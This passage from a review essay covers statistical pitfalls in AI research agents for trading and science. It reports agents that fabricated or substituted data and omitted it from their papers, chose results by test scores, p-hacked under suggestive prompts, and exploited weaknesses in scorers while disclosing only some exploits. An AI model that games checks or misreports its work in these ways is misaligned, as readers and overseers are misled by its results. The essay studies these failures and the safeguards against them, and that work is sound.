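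It proposed 280 signals, of which 159 predicted returns in the expected direction with a t-statistic above 1.96. Many were variants of one another, and 38 remained after the researchers removed those that added nothing to the rest.

They then corrected for all 365 distinct signals tested in the study. The strictest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of tests, which raises the required t-statistic from about 2 to 3.8. Even so, 24 of the 38 passed, and 30 passed under a less strict method.

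Most of the signals that failed did so later, when the researchers checked whether they were new. Only eight earned returns that a standard five-factor model of share prices could not explain. In a separate test, nine of 34 still predicted returns once the researchers controlled for the ten most similar signals among 209 published ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that about six to nine signals survive the strictest filters.

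The longer history explains much of the contrast with Gencay's results. Over 61 years, the best of 365 independent worthless signals would be expected to have an annual Sharpe ratio of only about 0.38. The highest ratio among the 38 survivors was 0.54, less than a third of the ratio that failed in Gencay's five-year search.

A signal can also pass one reasonable correction and fail another. If the spread of scores were what luck alone would produce, a ratio of 0.54 would have a deflated value of about 0.90, below Gencay's threshold of 0.95.

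The study also had no held-out data. The share of proposals that passed the first test rose from 44% in the first round to 78% in the sixth, but the agent may have been learning either how markets work or the peculiarities of this sample. Liu and colleagues describe the process as an in-sample search and suggest that sceptical readers treat the surviving signals as candidates. Only 16 of the 38 signals were still significant after 2010, and the agent had received feedback based on those years too.

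### Controlling false discoveries as results arrive

The deflated Sharpe ratio suits an agent that reports its best strategy at the end of a search. An agent that reports discoveries as it goes must decide after each test whether the result counts as a discovery, before it knows how many more tests will follow. It can use online false-discovery control, which is designed to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported discoveries that are false.

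Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a research system around a version called LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery". LORD treats the permitted error rate as a budget. Each test spends some of it, and each discovery adds to it. A result counts as a discovery if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong when there is no real effect, is no higher than

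$$\alpha_t = g_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0)\sum_{\tau_j < t} g_{t-\tau_j}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate, $W_0$ is the starting budget, and $\tau_j$ is the position of the $j$-th discovery in the sequence of tests. The weights $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ add up to one and shrink over time, so a discovery helps the next test most.

In Sargsyan's illustration, an agent tries five ways to improve a program that classifies wines. The target is 5% and the starting budget is 0.005. The first weight is 0.0535, so the first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005, or 0.00027. The first p-value is below this threshold, so the result counts as a discovery and adds 0.045 to the budget for later tests. The second weight is 0.0116, so the second threshold is 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.0535 × 0.045, or about 0.0025.

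| Test | Change to the program | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different kernel (RBF) | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | Rescaled inputs | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | Tuned regularisation | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | Polynomial kernel | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | Fewer inputs | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The second change would have passed an ordinary 5% test. The significance threshold falls after each failure and rises after each discovery, so an agent that makes no discoveries will soon need very strong evidence to claim one.

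Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were true. An ordinary 5% test found 64% of the true ones, or about 128, but it also accepted about 90 of the 1,800 false ones, so about 41% of its discoveries were false. With LORD, only 1.1% of discoveries were false, well below the 5% target, but LORD found just 29% of the true hypotheses, less than half as many as the ordinary test.

Like the deflated Sharpe ratio, LORD depends on each test being sound. Sargsyan actually ran the wine experiment and scored the same five changes in two ways, with a correct ledger both times. A common test that treats overlapping samples as independent gave three of the changes p-values below 0.0001, and all three passed LORD. A valid test on separate data gave no p-value below 0.125, and none passed. The faulty test's false positive rate was 37% instead of 5%.

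LORD also assumes that earlier results do not affect later p-values. Sargsyan meets this assumption by giving each hypothesis its own validation data. This takes a lot of data in any field and is especially hard in trading, where there is only one history of prices.

### Trials that copy earlier ones or build on them

The formulas above assume independent trials, but an agent's trials are rarely independent. If it tests a rule with a 20-day average and then with a 21-day average, the two backtests will be almost identical. Testing a hundred such variants is hardly more likely to produce a good result by chance than testing one, so counting each as a separate trial sets the threshold too high.

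Researchers therefore try to estimate how many independent trials a search contains. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 trials into nine clusters of similar strategies. With nine trials, the luck threshold was 0.11 per month, and the chosen strategy's ratio of 0.09 gave a deflated value of 0.40. Counting all 2,304 trials, with the same spread of scores, would have more than doubled the threshold. The strategy failed either way, but in a closer case the choice of clusters could determine the result. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020), which describes a similar clustering method, notes that independence is hard to establish.

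In Gencay's main experiment, the agent's 99 valid strategies used only 22 different combinations of inputs. If we count 22 trials instead of 102 and keep the same spread, the deflated Sharpe ratio of the best strategy rises from 0.86 to about 0.96, just above the threshold. This adjustment is reasonable in principle, but here it would have let through a strategy whose ratio then fell to 0.18. Gencay counts each duplicate as a full trial, which is more cautious.

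Similar trials can also make luck look like repeated success. In *VST*, 47 of the 852 portfolios beat the luck threshold, but the portfolios were correlated, so the 47 could include many versions of one lucky portfolio. If the portfolios had been independent, this result would be strong evidence of a real effect, because fewer than one would be expected to beat the threshold by chance.

A more serious problem arises when an agent uses earlier results to design its next trial, because the formula can then set the threshold too low. Suppose an agent tests 20 unrelated assets over five years, none of which has a true return above cash. For its 21st trial, it tests a portfolio that buys the assets that rose and bets against those that fell, over the same five years. Every asset now contributes a profit, so the portfolio's expected Sharpe ratio is about 1.6. The formula's threshold for 21 independent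 trials is only 0.86, and it would take about 3,000 independent trials to raise it to 1.6.

Research agents routinely build new strategies from ones that did well in earlier tests. In Liu and colleagues' accounting study, the most robust signal came from the final round, when the agent combined two groups of signals that had done well in earlier rounds. Counting it as one of 365 trials probably understates how much the search contributed to its score. They also shuffled the data 1,000 times to see whether chance could reproduce each signal's result. But they did this only for the finished signals and did not rerun the agent, so the test does not account for the search either.

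Bailey and colleagues recommend that researchers treat each guided search as one trial and include only its final result. This requires several complete searches. Researchers can also run the agent from start to finish on data with no signal and see how good its best result looks. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, described earlier, used simulated returns in a similar way.

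### Searches that no ledger records

Suppose that 10,000 people each test a worthless strategy on the same five years of prices, and the best one, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.73, becomes famous. Descriptions of it enter a language model's training data. An agent built on that model later proposes the strategy and tests it once on the same five years. The agent's ledger correctly shows one trial, so the formula applies no deflation and the strategy passes with a value above 0.999.

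Gencay argues that this lower bar is appropriate for a hypothesis chosen before seeing any results, because there is no search to correct for. This is sound if the idea came from outside the data, but a language model's first idea may come from decades of other people's searches.

The accounting study is exposed to this problem because the model was trained on the finance literature, much of which analyses the same US shares. The researchers also used that literature to choose the eight pairs of themes. They cite earlier work in which 65% of 452 published signals failed under standard procedures and 82% failed after a correction for multiple testing, so the literature contains many false discoveries.

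Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that the agent was not just repeating what it had read. Only 11 of its 280 proposals were direct rediscoveries of published signals, and 18% of those passed the first test, compared with 62% of new combinations. But earlier searches can still inflate the results of a new combination, because they selected its components. If earlier researchers kept two accounting ratios because both happened to do well after 1963, a signal that combines them will probably do well on the same data.

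Nobody can include researchers' past searches in the count of strategies tried, because most researchers never reported how many they tried. Holding back part of the historical data does not solve the problem if the model has read about that period. Bailey and colleagues raised the same objection about human researchers in 2014, because anyone with market experience already knows roughly how the held-out years turned out.

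## Selective analysis and test-data leakage in automated science

Agents that do research outside trading can also search through results and report the best one. Machine-learning researchers guard against this by splitting their data in three. They fit models on training data, choose the best model on validation data, and measure its performance once on test data. If test scores influence the choice, the chosen model's score is inflated, like the Sharpe ratio of a trading strategy chosen using the years reserved for testing it. Social scientists often have no separate test data, only one dataset that they could reasonably analyse in many ways, so an agent can try different analyses until one supports the hypothesis.

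*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. It used an invented task so that the underlying models could not have read about it. The systems had to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, for example that a string has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red.

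### Easy benchmarks, substitute data and arbitrary metrics

To test whether the systems would favour easy benchmarks, the researchers offered them 20 datasets from five difficulty levels, shuffled and given random five-letter names. The prompt listed the best known score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones, and asked the system to choose four. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its selections from the easiest level, compared with 18% when the prompt left out the scores. Agent Laboratory was instead biased towards the top of the list, choosing the first four datasets in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

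The preference for easy datasets may come from treating a high published score as a sign of a well-established benchmark, rather than from trying to look good, but the effect on the paper is the same.

To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. A program that has learned the rule perfectly then agrees with only 80% or 70% of the labels, so a score clearly above that suggests that the program has seen them. The researchers ran each system 20 times and found no case in which it had looked at the test labels.

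They did find that The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five runs, three times with a perfect score, after using only part of the dataset or making up a new one. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, and neither resulting paper mentioned it.

The test could also have missed smaller leaks. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60%, on a task where guessing gets 50%. A leak that raised a poor method from 50% to 60% would have stayed below the ceiling.

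To test for metric misuse, the researchers defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one version scored lower. A system that reported selectively would mention only the higher score.

Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-weighted measure in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, including the ten where it was the lower of the two. When the prompt listed the colour-weighted measure first, the system reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, often substituting another measure. These choices look arbitrary rather than opportunistic, but they still prevent readers from comparing results.

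### Reversing the test scores

Both systems run several experiments and then ask a language model which one to develop or report. To find out whether test scores influenced that decision, Luo and colleagues collected sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then copied each set and reversed only the test scores.

Suppose the five experiments have validation accuracies of 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 70%, and the same accuracies on the test data. In the altered version, the validation accuracies stay the same, but the first experiment's test accuracy falls to 70% and the last experiment's rises to 90%. A selector that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments as before.

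The table shows how often each system chose each experiment, in 200 trials per column.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
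| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst validation score and the best test score about half the time. It had never chosen that experiment before. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but by less.

The reversed records should also have looked suspicious, because a model that does badly on the data it was fitted to and very well on new data is usually the result of a mistake. The systems often treated such a model as the best result available.

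Choosing a method by its test score inflates the published score more when the test set is small. With 10,000 test examples, as here, luck typically moves an accuracy of 70% by about half a percentage point, so choosing the best of five equally good methods would add only about half a point. With 100 test examples, it would add about five points. Backtests resemble the smaller test set because five years of returns are a noisy test of a strategy, so choosing a strategy by its backtest would inflate the reported result more than in this study.

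The underlying models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the design flaw does not depend on the model. Any selector that can see test scores may use them, and a developer can prevent this by hiding the scores until the choice is final. Readers cannot be expected to notice the problem afterwards, since an automated auditor that saw only the finished papers judged them correctly just 51% of the time.

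### Significant findings in data with no effects

Newer models also have this problem. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four current agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. A single test chosen in advance would have produced a significant result 5% of the time.

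These rates are higher than the 16% to 44% that Liu found with simulated stock returns, probably in part because these agents were asked for a compelling finding, which nearly rules out a negative answer. Liu's agents had to judge whether a forecast worked, so "no" was a normal answer. An agent asked for a compelling finding could still have reported that nothing in the data was significant, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in almost half of its runs.

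The agents often tried to correct for the number of tests they had run. Gunsilius and colleagues show that this did not restore the 5% false-positive rate, because the agents had used the data to decide which tests to count. Suppose an agent looks at a chart of 40 groups, tests only the four that stand out, and corrects for four tests. That correction is too small because the agent had already used the chart to rule out the other 36 groups.

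The researchers propose a correction that does not require a list of trials. An agent is a program, so they can reset it and run it again on random parts of the data. They check whether it chooses the same analysis more often when that analysis happens to look good. If the original p-value was $p$, they estimate

$$\lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{agent chooses the analysis} \mid \text{its p-value is at most } p)}{\Pr(\text{agent chooses the analysis})}.$$

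The corrected p-value is $\lambda p$. By Bayes' rule, this is the chance that an analysis the agent has chosen would give a p-value of $p$ or lower if there were no real effect.

For example, suppose an agent studies the effect of a minimum wage on teenagers and on adults, and reports only the result with the lower p-value. If neither group is affected, it reports teenagers half the time. When the teenagers' p-value is 0.05 or less, it reports them 97.5% of the time, because the adults' p-value is rarely lower. So $\lambda$ is 0.975/0.5, or 1.95, and a reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975. This is the chance that at least one of two independent tests gives a p-value of 0.05 or less.

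On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time, so it needed no correction. On data about immigration and support for the welfare state, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search, but it still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Correcting for this raises a p-value of 0.03 to 0.07.

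A value of one does not guarantee that an analysis is free of selection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 may have settled on its analysis of the minimum-wage data because it had read the original study, and rerunning the agent is no better than a trial ledger at revealing searches done in earlier work. The method also assumes a fixed prompt, so it misses selection by a user who reads the results and then asks for a different analysis. Its theory assumes that observations are independent draws, which fits survey data better than price histories.

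### Requests that agents refuse and requests they follow

Asking for a compelling finding is a mild form of pressure. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tried stronger and weaker instructions. P-hacking is data snooping in pursuit of a significant p-value. The researchers ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, using four published papers and eight prompts, for an average of ten sessions per combination of model, paper and prompt.

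Under ordinary prompts, the agents' estimates were consistent. The agents also refused direct requests to produce a significant result. But they searched through many specifications when a prompt presented this as a legitimate way to explore the data. They seem to have recognised p-hacking more from the user's wording than from the task itself.

This is a problem because few users explicitly ask for misconduct. An agent asked to explore other reasonable approaches is following good practice if it reports all of them, but it is p-hacking if it reports only the best. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes an extreme case in which agents given such a prompt abandoned their correct judgement that an analysis could not be completed and made up plausible results.

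A user can also influence the conclusion without asking for a particular result. In another experiment, Liu gave three agents identical samples of simulated returns and changed one sentence in the instructions. One version added that earlier research had found a real signal, and another added that timing the market was very unlikely to work. The table shows how often each agent concluded that its forecasts worked.

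| Agent | Told it is unlikely to work | No added sentence | Told that earlier research found a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Some change is reasonable, since a statement about earlier research is a kind of evidence. But the optimistic sentence also led to more false positives in samples with no signal. If the agent reports only that the forecasts work, readers cannot tell how much of that conclusion came from the data.

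The levels in the table are less reliable than the differences. The samples contained duplicated random shocks, and some of Terra's forecasting models exploited them. This happened in 19 runs with no added sentence and 17 with the optimistic sentence, but only five with the sceptical one.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

Changing the instructions can alter an agent's conclusion even if its estimates stay much the same. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of analysis (which countries, variables and models to use) from the conclusion the agent draws from the estimates. They asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Human teams had already tested the same hypothesis on the same data, and only eight of 72 had concluded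 that the data supported it.

Each agent did the task 20 times under each of three prompts. The neutral prompt only described the task. A second prompt told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it favoured tougher immigration laws. The confirmatory prompt told the agent to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

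| | Neutral | Stated belief | Confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Claude Code: estimates significantly in favour | 18.7% | 18.6% | 26.0% |
| Codex: runs that supported the hypothesis | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates significantly in favour | 23.4% | 26.5% | 24.7% |

The stated belief made little difference to either agent's verdicts. The confirmatory prompt raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, although about three-quarters of its estimates still did not significantly favour the hypothesis. The same prompt had little effect on Codex.

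Alizadeh and colleagues argue that Claude Code reached its new verdicts mainly by omitting a decision rule from its plans. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of 20 plans contained an explicit rule, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, eight of 20 did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis.

Their counts suggest that missing rules are only part of the explanation. Since 18 runs supported the hypothesis and only 12 lacked a rule, at least six of the eight runs with a rule also supported it. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. Codex wrote no explicit rule in any of its neutral runs, yet its verdicts in those runs were similar to Claude Code's.

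In three confirmatory runs, Claude Code openly loosened the standard. In one, it declared support because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the expected direction, but all 18 came from overlapping data, so they could easily share one chance pattern. In another, it counted a result with a p-value of 0.10.

A rule written in advance does not help much if the agent makes it easy to satisfy. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the study, describes a run in which Claude Code had received the stated belief. To declare support, the corresponding neutral run required four of six separate estimates to be significant, along with three of ten further checks. The run with the stated belief required only that one combined estimate be significant and that four of the six separate estimates have the right sign. The combined estimate's p-value was exactly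 0.050, so the agent declared support, which the stricter rule would not have allowed.

Claude Code was following an instruction in the confirmatory runs, so the result does not show that it would slant a conclusion unprompted. But someone who reads the conclusion without seeing the prompt could be misled. That reader would do better to check the table of estimates, which the prompt barely changed.

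A plan also does not limit how many analyses an agent runs. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run, but it delivered 53 on average and exceeded its plan in every run. Codex planned 19 and delivered 18, though some of its runs delivered only two.

### How much reasonable analyses differ

When reasonable analyses of the same data disagree, an agent can find a favourable result without breaking any rules. In one study, 29 human teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

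In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with agents. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets: the football data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. They fixed the quantity each agent had to estimate, so the agents could not disagree just because they answered different questions. A separate AI auditor read each session and excluded about a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results or a wrong estimate.

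The remaining analyses still gave conflicting results. On the voter survey, some found that people who watched more television news had a larger gap between their ideology and their policy views, while others found a smaller gap. The agents had chosen different control variables, regression methods and survey years.

The prompts also assigned each agent one of five attitudes, from sceptical of the hypothesis to openly seeking support for it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those two extremes, depending on the dataset. Telling the agent to look for support had a much larger effect than calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible.

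The auditor excluded 23% of the analyses produced with a neutral prompt and 57% of those produced with the strongest request for confirmation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it excluded 5% and 48%. Bertran and colleagues report that the prompts shifted the conclusions even among the analyses that passed, so screening for errors does not remove the problem. The fault lies in choosing among analyses that may each be acceptable on their own.

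Suppose 30% of reasonable analyses support a hypothesis. Someone who commissions ten independent analyses has a 97% chance of getting at least one that supports it. If they publish only that one, a reviewer who checks every line will find nothing wrong with it.

The same problem arises with market data. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about how trading in SPY, the S&P 500 fund, changed between 2015 and 2024. Some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares. If a fund's price doubles while the number of shares traded stays the same, agents measuring dollars will report that trading doubled, while those measuring shares will report no change.

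Gao and Xiao also found that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had stable but different preferences among methods. Running one model many times can therefore understate the range of reasonable answers. *AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) used AI models to repeat an experiment first run with 164 human teams, and likewise found that the models concentrated on a narrow set of choices.

Agents' ability to run many analyses with little effort could also help expose selection. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) proposes an "agentic bootstrap", which compares a reported finding with the range of findings that agents produce when the prompt changes slightly. If most of those findings disagree with the reported one, a reader has reason to doubt it. Bertran and colleagues similarly recommend publishing the prompts and the full range of results alongside any analysis by an agent.

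### Whether better models are harder to sway

The many-analyst studies use real data, so nobody knows which answer is right. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, avoided this problem by simulating prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which took part in a merger. The mergers raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in the other three, for an average increase of 4.17% by the end of the period. The increases built up gradually, so even a competent analysis that averaged over all the months would estimate only about 2%.

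Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 models with three requests. The neutral request was to find out whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The second began with a stated wish to show that they do, and the third with a stated wish to show that they don't. Allen and Peterson measured accuracy under the neutral request and calculated the percentage by which the estimates shrank under the third. For example, a fall from 2% to 0.5% would be a drop of 75%.

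The models that were most accurate under the neutral request tended to lower their estimates the most. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all lowered theirs sharply. The pattern also appeared when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops. A more capable analyst knows more ways to analyse the data, so it has more ways to reach the answer a user wants.

The measure may exaggerate this trade-off. A model that finds almost no effect under the neutral request can't lower its estimate much further, so poor accuracy can look like resistance to pressure. Allen and Peterson also recorded every conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model calculated 1.8% both times but called it an effect the first time and insignificant the second, its recorded estimate would fall from 1.8% to zero. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a changed verdict, as with Claude Code,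 rather than a changed calculation.

An agent could also satisfy the third request by reporting only the three departments where prices did not rise. Each figure would be correct, but the reader would still draw the wrong conclusion.

All 14 models are now old, so the trend may not have continued. The results of Gunsilius and colleagues suggest at least that selective reporting persists in stronger models.

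Pressure can also come from what a model already believes. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which four agents analysed the effect of an exposure that researchers presented as either alcohol or vaccination. The models expected alcohol to be harmful and vaccination not to be. In both cases, the correct analysis adjusted for the characteristics people had before the exposure.

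When the data contained a harmful effect, all four agents were more likely to try a further adjustment if they thought the exposure was vaccination. This adjustment used information from after the exposure, and it made the harm look smaller. Such adjustments can remove part of a real effect. For example, if alcohol raises blood pressure and high blood pressure causes strokes, comparing only people with the same later blood pressure hides some of the strokes that alcohol caused.

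When the data contained no effect, the same adjustment made the exposure look harmful. Two of the four agents then became more likely to use the adjustment for alcohol instead. Three of the four also ran more commands after seeing the correct result if they thought the exposure was alcohol, where finding no harm was unexpected.

Checking a surprising result more carefully is sensible, but it introduces bias if the agent stops as soon as the result matches its expectations, because errors in the expected direction then get less scrutiny. For example, an agent that expects a trading signal to work could check a disappointing backtest for bugs but accept a profitable one.

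### Agents that reported problems

Some agents have disclosed such problems unprompted. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system that worked on 14 problems, mostly in quantum information and computing, over six days in October 2026. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote and tested their own solutions, and a separate program that they could not change scored the results. Each agent also had to submit a lab notebook.

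The agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring four times, usually within a single round, and disclosed two of these exploits in their notes. Agents also reported faults in how the operator had set up the tasks. This is better than the behaviour of Agent Laboratory, whose papers did not mention the substitute data, but with only four cases, the true disclosure rate could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

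Disclosing an exploit in a notebook also did not lower its high score. The system chose which solutions to build on mainly by their public scores, so later agents could inherit the exploit as a promising starting point unless somebody read the notes and fixed the scoring.

In three later runs, agents also chose the problem and wrote the scoring program themselves. Another agent then audited the program, and a third checked the final solution without seeing how the program scored it. In one audit, the agent rejected a task before the search began because the record to beat was out of date, which prevented a false claim of progress. All three runs matched the existing record, and the system reported them as ties.

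In one of those runs, however, the scoring program gave better scores to worse solutions, and none of the checks detected the error. The audit looked for invalid solutions that the program would accept, and the final check recalculated the value of the solution, so a program could pass both and still reward the worse of two valid solutions.

Where an agent discloses a problem may matter as much as whether it does. In one of the Agent Laboratory runs with substitute data, the system recorded in its logs that it had created a synthetic dataset to speed up training, but it left this reason out of the finished paper. As in the two cases Ganesan describes, the information was in the working notes, where someone reading only the results would not have found it.

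## Restricting what the agent can write

A designer can rule out some errors by not letting the agent write analysis code. Instead, the agent combines operations from an approved list, and a program that people wrote and tested carries them out. Guo and colleagues rebuilt AQuA this way after a reviewing agent approved the signal that used the whole day's volume.

### Formulas that cannot read the future

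AQuA's agents build each trading signal from raw market data, such as prices, returns and volume. They can use time-series operations to summarise an asset's recent past, for example by calculating a standard deviation over the last 20 days. Cross-sectional operations compare assets at a single moment, for example by ranking them. The agents can also use arithmetic and if-then conditions.

Guo and colleagues give this example:

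$$f = \text{rank}(\text{corr}(r, v, 20)) - \text{rank}(\text{std}(r, 20)).$$

Here $r$ is an asset's one-day return and $v$ is its one-day volume. The first half measures whether the asset's returns over the last 20 days were higher on days of heavy trading, then ranks the asset against the others. The second half ranks it by volatility over the same 20 days. If ranks run from 0 to 1, an asset that ranks 0.9 on the first measure and 0.2 on the second has a signal of 0.7.

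Suppose the system calculates this signal after the close on 30 June. The correlation and the standard deviation use only the 20 trading days up to 30 June. The rankings compare values just calculated for 30 June, and the subtraction uses the two ranks, so no step uses data from July.

The same reasoning applies to longer formulas. If an operation reads only present and past values, and those values depend only on present and past data, then so does its result. The agent can nest operations to any depth without introducing look-ahead, as long as the operations and timestamps are correct. People have to check each operation once instead of every formula.

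Calculating the old volume ratio at 11:00 requires the volume from 11:00 until the close. Every window the agent can use at 11:00 ends at 11:00, so no combination of operations can produce that ratio. The agent can still divide the latest volume by the volume at the same time a day earlier, which takes only a lag and a division.

The agent also cannot change how the system scores a signal. Before the search starts, people fix the division of the data by date, the inputs, the returns to predict and the scoring program. Guo and colleagues write the score of the $k$-th proposal as

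$$s_k = \mathcal{V}(C(\theta_k); S), \qquad \theta_k \in \Theta.$$

The agent chooses a specification $\theta_k$ from the permitted set $\Theta$, the system turns it into a runnable program $C(\theta_k)$, and the evaluator $\mathcal{V}$ scores it. $S$ is everything people fixed in advance, and no permitted specification can alter it. This prevents tampering, but an agent could still exploit a weakness in the scoring program, as some of the agents in Ganesan's study did.

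A second AQuA system uses the same approach to develop forecasting models for US shares. Its agent edits a configuration file, for example to replace one part of a neural network. Each edit produces one new model, and the data stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the edit or from chance in training.

### Checking a proposal while the agent builds it

In Gencay's system, the agent assembles a strategy by calling tools one at a time. One tool adds a feature, such as momentum over 252 trading days. Others combine features and set how the result is turned into a portfolio. A program checks each call immediately. If the agent names a feature that does not exist, it receives an error message and can correct the call before continuing.

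The program accepts only lags of zero or more, because a lag of −1 day would return tomorrow's value. The system contains the feature behind Gencay's planted look-ahead strategy, but one label excludes that feature from both the catalogue the agent sees and the set of features the program accepts. The agent therefore could not use it even by guessing its name.

With these tools, GPT-4.1 produced 99 valid proposals out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 produced 80 out of 100. Of Claude's 20 invalid proposals, 16 used the same feature role twice and four were empty. In a comparison run, a model wrote each strategy as structured text (JSON), and nothing checked the strategy as the model wrote it. All 60 of its proposals failed because they contained invalid feature names or parameters.

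This comparison shows that the tools made the agent far more productive, but not that they prevented 60 leaks, because the final check rejected all 60 faulty proposals before any could produce a misleading backtest. Gencay credits both the immediate checks and the tools' list of every feature's exact parameters for the improvement, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Zhang uses JSON too, but with a much smaller vocabulary. A proposal states an entry time, a condition based on earlier price moves, and one of two types of option trade. For example, one might be to sell a put option at 10:30 if the fund has risen 0.5% since the open, and buy a cheaper put as insurance. Before running a test, the program rejects any proposal with an extra field or an unknown term.

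In an earlier version, the model returned Python code, so Zhang had to remove passwords from the environment and block access to other software. Even then, the code could do things the evaluator was not designed to handle. A JSON proposal contains nothing to execute, so these precautions are unnecessary.

A fixed format also makes it easier to count trials. Zhang's program can compare two proposals field by field, and it rejects any that changes only one number in an earlier idea. It accepts at most two proposals from each family of similar ideas. A budget of 50 trials therefore covers 50 distinct ideas, although their results may still be correlated.

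### What can still go wrong

A wrong timestamp can defeat this scheme, even though each operation reads only the current and earlier rows. Suppose a data file labels a row "11:00" but the row covers trades from 11:00 to 11:05. If the system treats that row as available at 11:00, it gives every formula five minutes of future data. The AQuA formula above has a similar weakness. If $v$ is the calendar day's total volume and the system reads it at 11:00, the formula again uses volume from later that day.

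An approved operation can itself be faulty. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026), a benchmark of leaks in backtests, deliberately replaces trailing averages with centred ones, which include data from before and after each date. Suppose a share closes at 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20 from Monday to Friday. The five-day average centred on Wednesday is 14, so a rule that buys when the price is below the average would buy on Wednesday at 10, just before the price doubles. The average of the prices available by Wednesday is 10, so the rule would not buy if it used only those prices.

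In a restricted system, such a fault affects every formula that uses the operation, but it is easier to find than a fault in one of a thousand scripts. People can check each operation with the test from *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, which alters later prices.

Restricting the agent's vocabulary does not affect which assets are in the data. In *From Hypotheses to Factors*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a small set of backward-looking operations for building cryptocurrency signals. Before the search, they removed coins with fewer than 180 days of trading history or low average volume. They do not say whether these filters used only the data available on each date.

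If coins were selected using their full history, a coin that launched in January and collapsed in April would never have entered the backtest. The agent's best signals favoured small, thinly traded coins, which are probably the most likely to fail this way. The final portfolio's Sharpe ratio of 1.55 on later data could therefore be too high, even if none of the formulas used future data.

Knowledge of later events from a model's training data can still influence which formulas the agent proposes. The later data in Huang and colleagues' study start in 2024, and GPT-5.4's training data probably cover at least part of that period.

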